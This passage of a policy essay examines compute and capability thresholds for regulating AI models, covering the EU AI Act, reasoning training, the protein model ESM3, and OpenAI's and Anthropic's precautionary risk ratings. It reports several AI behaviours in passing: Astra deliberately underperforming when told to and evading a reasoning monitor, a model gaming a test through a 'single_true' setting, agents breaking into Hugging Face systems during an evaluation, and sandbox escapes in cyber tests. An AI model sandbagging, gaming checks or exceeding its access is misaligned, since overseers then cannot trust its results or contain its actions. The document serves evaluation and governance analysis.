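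General scores may not reflect the specific abilities that the laws are about. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between individual benchmarks and its index, but the lowest was 0.46, even though the benchmarks are part of the index. Zhang and colleagues broke the scores on their six benchmarks into underlying factors. Three factors accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation, and only the first rose clearly with compute. If a dangerous skill depends mostly on that first, general factor, compute is a fair guide to it. Some skills vary more independently, and for those a compute threshold could be badly wrong even when the overall correlation is strong.

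### Counting errors at 10^25

Few models have both a public compute estimate and a comparable capability score, but enough do for a small example. The EU's standard for high-impact capabilities is the level of the most advanced models. The table applies a loose version of that standard as of August 2025, along with the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The compute figures come from Gupta and colleagues, except for DeepSeek-V3's, which comes from the treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues, who also described that model as near the state of the art at the time.

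| | Near the state of the art, August 2025 | Well behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 | GPT-5 (presumed; no published figure) | GPT-4 (2.2 × 10^25) |
| Below 10^25 | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) | Claude 2 (3.9 × 10^24), Falcon 180B (3.8 × 10^24) |

The threshold wrongly includes GPT-4 and misses DeepSeek-V3, and moving it can't fix both errors. Any threshold low enough to include DeepSeek-V3 would also include Claude 2 and Falcon 180B, an open model from 2023, because both used more compute than DeepSeek-V3. Which models count as errors also depends on the capability standard. If the standard were GPT-4's own ability, the threshold would be right to include GPT-4 but would still miss DeepSeek-V3.

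Five models chosen because their figures are available can't give an error rate. Much of the mismatch between their compute and capability comes from improvements in methods over the two years they span. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found the same effect on two benchmarks, where newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 outperformed older ones that had used as much compute.

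### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, who headed the research lab of the Canadian developer Cohere, makes the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls existing thresholds shortsighted and expects them to fail to reduce risk.

Small models can beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best daily score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39 per cent to 77 per cent in about two years. Over that time, more and more of the larger models submitted scored below the best small one.

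Hooker argues that capability depends on more than compute, and that the capability gained from a given amount of compute keeps changing. Developers who remove duplicates and poor material from their training data can reach the same performance with less training. After pre-training, they can teach a model to follow instructions, reason step by step, use tools or look things up with few or no extra training operations. New designs can change the relationship between compute and capability altogether, as convolutional networks did for images and the transformer did for language. She expects another such change because current networks use compute inefficiently. Much of the gain from extra size is better performance on rare features of the data, which a more efficient design might learn with less compute.

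She also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Researchers often base scaling laws on fewer than 100 models. Coding ability has followed a regular curve over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. She concludes that there is no scientific basis for treating 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as the point where new risks begin.

Her last arguments concern harm. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but they already did so far below 10^25 operations. A compute threshold treats two models with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one had safety training. A product may chain several models that are each below the threshold. Models that serve many languages need more compute for each language they add, so a single threshold may penalise them for being useful to more people. Cohere's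 *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy summary of the essay, separates the claim that compute doesn't determine how capable a model is from the claim that capability doesn't determine how much risk it poses. A better measure of compute would help only with the first problem.

Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with a relative one that covers the top 5 to 10 per cent of models on an index of several measures. She also asks for clear rules on how to count operations, and the European Commission has since largely supplied these for the EU.

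### What a first filter has to do

Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that a filter doesn't need to rank every model correctly as long as it catches the most capable ones. Transformer granted that small models sometimes outperform larger ones but argued that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler think it is misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better than compute thresholds, because the two work together.

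This reply also answers Hooker's leaderboard examples. Falcon 180B and Llama-3 8B are both below every general threshold now in force for systemic risk or frontier models, so a filter does not have to distinguish between them. Hooker also compares the models by parameter count, which makes the smaller model's better result look more surprising than it is. Falcon has more than 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but, by the estimates given earlier for the Llama model, used only four to five times as much compute.

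The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest an explanation for such cases. Among models without post-training, those with more compute quite often score lower than those with less, but the highest score reached after post-training rises much more consistently with compute. Falcon, a large model, fell well short of what its compute allowed. If a model like that were above a threshold, the only consequence for the regulator would be an unnecessary test.

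The filter argument also addresses the point about safety training. If two models have equal compute but one is safer, the tests after the filter are supposed to reveal the difference. Hooker's complaint that nobody can say where danger begins is harder to dismiss. It doesn't rule out setting a threshold for practical convenience, but it undermines any claim that models below the threshold are safe.

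Improvements in data quality and post-training make the filter less reliable over time. As long as the leading developers apply the same improvements to larger models, the frontier stays above the threshold, and regulators see each new ability there first. But smaller models may acquire a dangerous ability later, and it can still do harm after the frontier has moved on. How soon they acquire it depends on the ability. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the ceiling on scores for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 per cent on hard mathematics between the earliest and latest dates in their data, but only from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test that relies more on knowledge. Large models may therefore keep their lead for some time if helping with a weapon mostly requires knowing obscure facts. But if it is more like solving mathematics problems, a threshold that worked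 when the ability first appeared will soon miss models that have it.

The reply does not cover Hooker's remaining cases, because catching frontier models does nothing about toxic text or leaked private data from small models, or about systems built from several small models. Heim and Koessler would leave many of these harms to other laws, which is reasonable provided those laws are enacted.

### Why reasoning training breaks a single total

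When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, according to a 2025 analysis by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind's AI Policy Perspectives newsletter. Total training compute was therefore almost the same as pre-training compute. Reasoning training has since made the total much less informative.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text, most of which has little to do with solving hard problems. Reasoning training starts with the pre-trained model and usually sets it problems with answers that software can check. The model makes many attempts, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The model already knows a good deal of subjects like chemistry and algebra, so reasoning training mostly teaches it to use that knowledge over a long chain of steps, notice mistakes and try again.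 A small amount of it can therefore improve a model a lot, but the model has to be strong to begin with.

Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, at its high setting. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA question set, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77. On hard mathematics problems, they scored 50 and 95 per cent. The reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and Epoch AI expects that the same amount of extra pre-training would have changed the scores very little. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, so both the pairing and the compute figure are best guesses. The starting model is less uncertain for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 per cent after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That training took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training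 the base model.

GPT-4o scores 1.77 on the capability scale and o1 scores 2.28, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. With k at 0.168, a developer using fixed methods would need about 21 times as much compute to gain that much, and between 13 and 70 times across the range of k. This estimate extrapolates a long way from a slope based on Llama models, and some of the gain comes from o1 thinking longer when answering, which isn't training. Even so, adding less than 10 per cent to the total helped produce a gain that would otherwise have taken a very large increase in pre-training.

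Suppose one developer uses 1.1 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and stops there. Another uses 9 × 10^24 for pre-training and a tenth as much again for reasoning training, which makes 9.9 × 10^24. The EU's presumption covers the first model and not the second, though the second is probably far more capable. Lowering the threshold wouldn't restore the right order. Epoch AI makes a related point about updates. If pre-training were simply becoming more efficient, legislators could adjust the number from time to time, but they can't do that reliably when an operation in one stage is worth many times as much as an operation in another. They could in principle give reasoning compute a higher weight. Nobody knows what the weight should be, and it would vary with the strength of the base model and of the reward model that grades the answers. (OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models, whose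 training the EU's count excludes, for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.)

Reasoning training makes total compute a less reliable guide to capability, but the size of this distortion may change. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At that rate, reasoning training that began at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up within about half a year. Its growth would then have to slow, because developers would run out of chips. Each further operation might also add less capability than the early ones did. If so, total compute would become a better guide again, but the relationship between compute and capability would differ from the one legislators had in mind.

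### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Evidence from 2025 counts against Transformer's claim about the frontier. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. On the scale from Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. With fixed methods, that gain would have taken about 28 times as much compute, or between 16 and 106 times across the range of k. GPT-5 probably achieved it with less than GPT-4.5 used, helped by reasoning training and longer thinking at its high setting.

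This is one pair of models from one company, and the compute figures are outside estimates. It still shows that the largest training run needn't produce the most capable model, even for a single developer in a single year. A threshold linked to the size of the largest run would have ranked the two in the wrong order. A fixed threshold still covers the more capable model if that model's compute is above it. GPT-5 very likely passed 10^25, but it is much less clear whether it passed 10^26, the number American state laws use.

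The best score by any model on Epoch AI's index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A later report by Jean-Stanislas Denain and Alexander Barry, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A curve of capability against compute fitted only to models from before 2024 would probably underestimate the capability of later models.

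### The same model with more time to think

A model's capabilities can change after training, even though its training compute is fixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tracked how often models of different ages succeeded as testers let them produce more tokens. At the largest token budget, newer models usually did better, but how reliably they did so depended on the task. The study reports this as a rank correlation, which can be converted to the share of model pairs in which the newer model did better. Ignoring ties, that share was about 97 per cent on cybersecurity challenges, 93 per cent on FrontierMath (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 71 per cent on the software benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and 53 per cent on HealthBench, where chance would give 50 per cent.

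Newer models also tended to start improving at smaller token budgets. On some benchmarks, but not others, they then gained more from each further tenfold increase in tokens. A regulator therefore can't correct for inference compute by multiplying every score by the same factor.

A model's capability score depends on how many tokens it is allowed to use, which complicates the test of the proxy. A model that falls below the capability standard with a few thousand tokens may pass it with a few million, so an old model can move from one column of the two-by-two table to the other without further training. Tools have a similar effect. Epoch AI's analysis shows that OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without them, and cites Claude Code as an example of a product that makes its underlying model much better at programming.

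Anyone checking a threshold should state the budget and tools along with the score. For a dangerous ability, the sensible budget is what a determined attacker could spend, since testing with an average customer's budget would make the threshold look safer than it is.

### ESM3 and the problem of narrow models

General models can do better or worse than expected from their compute. Compute is also a poor guide to specialised models, which can be excellent at one task and useless at everything else. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a test of picking out objects in pictures, while Google's more general PaliGemma, with 3 billion, scored 73.4. They mention target identification as one use for this kind of skill. Any threshold set for general models would be far too high to catch such a small system.

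Biology worries people most. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU should place the protein model ESM3 under its strictest duties for AI models. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, works with a protein's sequence, three-dimensional shape and function. Users supply what they know about a protein and the model fills in the rest, which lets them design proteins that don't exist in nature. The model comes in three sizes, with 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the other two are available only through the company's interface, which filters requests.

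Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. They cite earlier mathematical work suggesting that making several steps easier raises the chance of a successful attack. They also argue that having more than a billion parameters is a sign of generality under the Act's recitals, that the annex on designation mentions biological sequences, and that the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. They accept that the rules don't currently cover ESM3, because only a general-purpose model can count as a systemic risk and ESM3 fails the guidelines' language criterion for general-purpose status.

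The compute figure in this argument doesn't hold up. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10^24 operations for the smallest model, trained on 771 billion tokens, and say that even this version is ten times above the EU's indicative figure of 10^23. But the standard formula gives a very different answer:

6 × 1.4 billion × 771 billion ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 operations

The small model would have had to go through its data about 165 times to reach the stated total. The 98-billion-parameter model would need fewer than two and a half passes, so the figure very probably belongs to that one. If so, the small model, which anyone can download, is more than ten times below 10^23 unless EvolutionaryScale repeated the data many times. The large model, at about 10^24, is behind a filter. Qureshi and colleagues base their argument about danger on the small, open model, but the compute figure they use seems to describe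 the large, restricted one.

The danger is also uncertain. Qureshi and colleagues rated the steps by reading ESM3's documentation, and they acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and not backed by any experiment. If, hypothetically, each of the seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 0.8 per cent of the time. Raising four of the steps to 60 per cent doubles that to 1.6 per cent, but raising them to 51 per cent increases it by less than a tenth. Knowing that four steps get easier is little use unless somebody measures how much easier they are than with the tools biologists already have. Qureshi and colleagues also cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much to real-world risk.

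So the case for treating ESM3 as a systemic risk is unproven, but the criticism of the rules is stronger. A requirement about human language is a poor way to screen for biological danger because it would exclude a protein model, however dangerous. Lowering the general compute threshold wouldn't help much either. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would cover dozens of chatbots but still miss the open version of ESM3, which was trained with about 1/150 of that compute.

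A separate, lower threshold for biology has the same weakness. Hooker notes that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded the American threshold of 10^23 for biological models about sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. A narrow model's abilities depend heavily on its data and purpose, so a rule for such models probably has to address both directly. Qureshi and colleagues suggest several changes, including dropping the language requirement from the guidelines and adding biological models to the EU's export controls, though none of these could recall the copies of ESM3 that people have already downloaded.

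### The missing figures for 2026

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,200 machine-learning systems, more than enough to study how compute and capability moved together in the past. But Denain notes that his trends leave out many of the best models, such as o1, because nobody outside the companies has a usable estimate of their compute. The same is true of the closed models of 2026, so the evidence for thresholds largely omits the models they are meant to catch.

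Many of the remaining models are open models from developers with fewer chips, who have more reason to economise, so they may make compute look less important than it is for the richest companies. Developers also distilled some of them from larger closed models, which makes small training runs look more productive than they would be without the larger models.

Without compute figures for the closed models, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 were an exception or the start of a pattern. They can't tell how much of a current model's training is reinforcement learning, or whether reinforcement learning still adds as much capability per operation as it did for o1. They also can't count the highly capable models that a threshold of 10^26 operations misses, because a model with no compute figure might be on either side of it.

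Developers could answer these questions for their own models. The EU's AI Office could begin to answer them across companies by comparing the compute totals in providers' notifications with test results, and it could publish the error rates without revealing any company's compute total. The notifications wouldn't include models below 10^25 FLOP, so the office would also have to request compute figures for a sample of those models to estimate how many capable models the threshold misses.

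## Setting capability thresholds when tests cannot settle the question

A model that crosses a compute threshold should then be tested for what it can do, and companies have written capability thresholds for that stage. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since nobody can ethically test for the harms directly, a developer has to use test scores as a second proxy, after compute, and decide what to do when the scores are inconclusive.

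### From a harm scenario to a pass mark

OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is a good example because the company has published most of the steps in setting it. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the harm scenario for its "High" level, terrorists without state backing carry out biological or chemical attacks more often, using known agents.

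OpenAI classifies a model as High if it gives novices (people with only a basic technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. "Counterfactual" means that the comparison is with a novice who has unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year keeps this baseline from rising as older AI models become widely available. A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

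Nobody can test the High ability directly, so OpenAI looks for the step where a novice would get stuck. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main obstacles is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge (know-how that rarely gets written down) and working out why an experiment failed. Four proxy tests measure whether a model can supply that skill in writing. The table shows how Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, did on each.

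| Test | Content | Pass mark and where it comes from | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions on laboratory scenarios, some with images | 31%, about the 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 questions on errors planted in published procedures | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
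| Tacit knowledge | 60 multiple-choice questions on obscure practical know-how | 80%, the experts' consensus answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.4% | 63.5% |

A pass mark should leave a margin, so that a model reaches the mark before it reaches the dangerous level of capability. It isn't obvious that these marks do. The virology questions are so hard that the experts averaged 22 per cent, so even a mark of 31 per cent is above the average expert's score. A novice could presumably learn a lot from an adviser who is no better than the average virologist, so a more cautious developer might have set the mark at 22 per cent.

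OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions about dangerous biology, and without an adjustment those refusals would count as wrong answers. To be cautious, OpenAI's adjusted score counts every refusal as correct, which gives an upper bound. On the tacit knowledge test, Astra fails without the adjustment and passes with it, since its scores correspond to about 38 right answers, 16 refusals or partial answers and 6 wrong ones. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of its calculations. By that method the score would be 38 out of 44, or 86 per cent, which is still a pass.

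Astra passed three of the four tests when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution, but doesn't conclude from these results that Astra can help a novice make a weapon. It says further studies in real laboratories may change its conclusion.

The pass marks for Critical are based on less evidence. One test asks a model to predict how well altered versions of a virus's outer shell will package. OpenAI requires a correlation of 0.60 between prediction and experiment, a figure it calls preliminary and bases on expert guidance. Astra reached 0.53, and a simple baseline using an open protein model reached 0.29. For the other three tests, OpenAI says that setting a threshold is difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra passed none of the four, so OpenAI did not rate it Critical in biology. If the experts advising on the first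 test had preferred 0.50, Astra would have passed it, and no experiment shows which figure is right.

### What a low score can rule out

Tests like these are rule-out evaluations. A model that can't explain on paper why a laboratory procedure failed is unlikely to coach a novice through one, so a low score is good evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability. A high score is much weaker evidence that it has the ability, because the novice could still fail for lack of materials, manual skill or patience. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets Californian and European law, notes that passing an evaluation does not establish that a model has reached the threshold.

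A low score is reassuring only if the testers got the model to do its best, a process called elicitation. It includes better prompts, tools, extra training and several attempts at each question. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step (safety policy update log, Anthropic 2026). Because elicitation can fall short, OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Ruling out an ability requires an upper bound, so the developer has to add a margin to the measured result, and nobody knows how to calculate that margin.

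The model may also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of its deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that was underperforming on purpose, though these results aren't evidence that Astra does so unprompted.

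More ordinary faults in tests matter too. In an older test, a model had to identify which proteins in sets of five bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some early versions of the model inferred that only one did, because a setting visible in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. OpenAI is retiring the test.

Rule-out evaluations also stop working as models improve, because a model that passes all of them could be just below the threshold or far above it. Anthropic reached this point in February 2026 with its threshold for automating AI research. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to describe the risks of a model pursuing its own goals and explain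 how it had reduced them. The company had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so this duty no longer depended on testing for the threshold. A regulator could also use comparison with a reference model to decide when such a duty applies.

### When to test

Developers can't run every test every day, so their early frameworks specified how much progress could pass before the next round of testing. They measured progress mainly in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set the interval at a twofold increase, Anthropic's policy at fourfold, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework at sixfold. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, those intervals would produce six, three and two rounds of testing, respectively.

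The longer the interval between checks, the bigger the margin a pass mark needs, because a model just below the mark can keep improving until the next check. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model counted as safe only if one with six times the effective compute would still be below the threshold. This sixfold buffer covered the fourfold interval between checks, with a factor of 1.5 to spare. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, using the slope for Meta's Llama models, six times the compute adds about 0.3 units, so the pass mark would have to be about 0.3 units below the threshold.

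Anthropic dropped the buffer figure, admitting in October 2024 that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that existing techniques did not allow confident predictions of this kind. Reasoning training soon showed that such a buffer would have been fragile. The step from GPT-4o to o1 brought a gain of 0.51 units, more than the whole buffer, for probably less than a tenth more compute. That increase in raw compute is far too small to trigger a new test, even if tests were due at every doubling. Effective compute would have reflected the jump, but only after somebody had tested the new model, and the interval was meant to determine when to test.

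Anthropic had partly foreseen this and set a maximum time between tests, initially three months, to account for improvements made after the main training run. The company missed one deadline by three days, found that the schedule favoured frequent tests over thorough ones, and extended the limit to six months.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer uses compute intervals. It requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The company must also publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. OpenAI instead tests at each major release, using automated evaluations that it can repeat quickly and occasional deeper studies to check them. Under its governance framework,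 it also decides every six months whether the published risk assessment of its most capable models needs updating.

A fixed time interval is easier to enforce than an interval in effective compute, since anyone can see whether a report is late. But a fixed interval needs a larger margin when progress speeds up, because if a developer's models improve twice as fast, they improve twice as much in six months.

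### Trigger points and reference models in the EU

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, developers run lighter tests between full risk assessments. They run these tests at "trigger points", which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development or how widely people can use the model. In applying the Code, OpenAI gives two examples of trigger points, which are the release of an updated model and having reason to believe that a model's risks may have materially changed. Outsiders can see when an updated model is released. But a reason to believe that the risks have changed often comes from a test, so a developer that relied on this trigger alone might never run the test that would give it a reason.

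The Code also lets developers avoid repeating work by comparing a model with a "similarly safe or safer" one. The reference model must have been through a full assessment, with its risks found acceptable. A new model then qualifies for a particular risk if three things hold:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
- The new model scores no higher on light benchmarks, apart from measurement error.
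- No known difference in design, safeguards or use would increase the risk.

OpenAI uses this at its six-month check, where a model that qualifies needs no new report. OpenAI also skips the report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month.

The comparison is attractive because it doesn't require knowing where danger begins. If people have used a model for a year and a thorough assessment found its risks acceptable, a weaker model of the same kind is probably acceptable too. The reference model must have had its own full assessment. Otherwise, a developer that allowed one percentage point for measurement error and used each newly cleared model as the next reference could raise its models' scores by ten points over ten releases without ever doing a full assessment.

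Any mistake in assessing the reference model carries over to every model compared with it. The method also can't help with the models that worry people most, those more capable than every earlier model, because they have no reference model above them. Their developers have to go back to thresholds and tests.

### Treating a model as dangerous when nobody can rule it out

Developers have adopted a precautionary rule for models near a threshold. If they can't rule out that a model has crossed it, they act as though it has. OpenAI says it has done this "even in the absence of direct evidence". Under the edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied in May 2025, a model could keep the company's ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so a model close to one needed the stricter set, known as ASL-3.

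Claude Opus 4, released that month, was the first model to get ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons, but it had not established that the model had done so. In a small internal trial, people's plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. That is a large effect on written plans, but someone with such a plan would still be far from having a weapon.

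OpenAI did much the same two months later. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer, as High in biology, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had warned in June that its models were approaching the High level.

In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had given a model that rating. Much of the warning had come from a trend in earlier models' scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI's models scored 27 per cent on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and 76 per cent in November. OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model could reach High. The rating came about two months after that report, so the early planning had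 given OpenAI some time to prepare safeguards.

With Astra, a precautionary rating turned into a positive finding within four weeks. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, on the strength of a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

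- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the company's evidence as preliminary. By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to confirm the rating, which it set out in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI didn't trust this result, because Astra might have seen the flaws in training. In one task the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, and instead recalled and used a different published one. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol,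 and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

Cybersecurity tests can provide much stronger evidence than any developer has had for biology, because they closely resemble the harm itself. Researchers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated machine, and a working exploit proves that the model can write one. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a pathogen. Test results can therefore replace a precautionary rating in cybersecurity within weeks, but a rating in biology may stay precautionary for years.

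Even so, Astra's rating took some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of all severities, while the published expert assessments describe a browser and an operating system. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already called the High cybersecurity threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. Its author worried that High depends on a model "automating" attacks, although models might make human hackers far more effective well before that.

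#### What a false alarm costs

The precautionary rule has a gap in it, because taken literally nobody can rule out anything. Koessler and colleagues' complaint that companies neglect how likely harm is applies here too. A developer could close the gap by stating a probability. Precaution is worth its cost when:

probability of having crossed × harm expected if so × share of harm the safeguards prevent > cost of the safeguards

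Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards would cost $200 million over a model's life, that the expected harm from a dangerous model without them is $10 billion, and that they would prevent half of that harm. The developer should then use the safeguards if it thinks the model is more than 4 per cent likely to have crossed the threshold. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes the probability at which it would act, so outsiders can't tell whether "cannot rule out" means a 1 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance.

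OpenAI's precautions delayed parts of Astra's development and release. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because OpenAI had paused certain training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a cyber evaluation in July. OpenAI also offered the most advanced cyber features only to a small group of testers at first. It warned that its safety checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. A ChatGPT user can review a paused action and continue, but for a customer using the programming interface, the task stops. The monitoring also uses significant computing power.

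These restrictions provide protection if the model is dangerous, but if it isn't, defenders lose a tool that might have helped them find flaws before attackers did, and the model refuses biologists' harmless questions. Repeated false alarms could also make staff and customers take the next rating less seriously.

#### Developers as their own judges

The company that would bear the losses from a false alarm also decides whether to raise it. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends a rating and safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI wrote Astra's threshold and, in about four weeks, ran most of the tests, set stronger safeguards, judged them sufficient and released the model. Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating meant halting further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August OpenAI paused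 only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls. That may have been a reasonable reading of the rule, but no outsider had the authority to decide whether it was. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Outside organizations tested Astra. SecureBio examined its biological abilities, the security company Irregular examined its hacking, and the UK's AI Security Institute examined whether it could hide its reasoning from monitors. But the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, which most closely resemble real use.

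Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report. An outside review is compulsory only if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research, though a trust that oversees the company can also ask for one. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it calls that question subjective. A company that wanted to avoid a compulsory review could therefore decide that its model had not crossed the threshold.

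None of this shows that either company has misjudged a model on purpose. In all four cases above, the companies chose the more burdensome rating. But those are the cases the public knows about, and outsiders could not tell a model that a developer wrongly cleared from one it rightly cleared.

### Where direct measurement runs out

Better tests would reduce the need for precaution, but two of the most careful attempts at direct measurement have limits. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and finds the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This "time horizon" is easy to understand and doesn't depend on any single benchmark score.

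In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them are that long. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the data don't reach its horizon, the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. A model with a horizon of 30 hours may then look much like one with a horizon of 100. METR can still say that such a model's horizon is at least 16 hours, but a developer needs an upper limit to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy. Longer tasks would extend the range METR can measure, but somebody has to write them and pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each.

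In biology, the most direct evidence available is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some participants had help from mid-2025 AI models, while others had only the internet. Of those with AI help, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without. On its face, this result suggests that the precautions for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, which belong to the same generation of models, may have been unnecessary.

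The trial was too small to show that. The percentages are consistent with 4 completions among 77 people and 5 among 76. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of AI help runs from about nine percentage points worse to six points better, and six points better would mean nearly twice as many novices succeeding. The trial would have needed about 630 people, four times as many as it had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6 per cent. A trial of that size would be very expensive.

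The results appeared about six months after the testing, and by then developers had released more capable models. The trial was still worth running because it shows how poorly a good score on written questions can predict success in the lab. OpenAI's pass marks rely on some connection between the two, and a trial like this is the only way to find out how strong it is. A developer could make such trials more useful by starting one with each model generation, to learn over time how much its quick tests overstate the help a novice gets.

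### A doubled pace of research as an indicator

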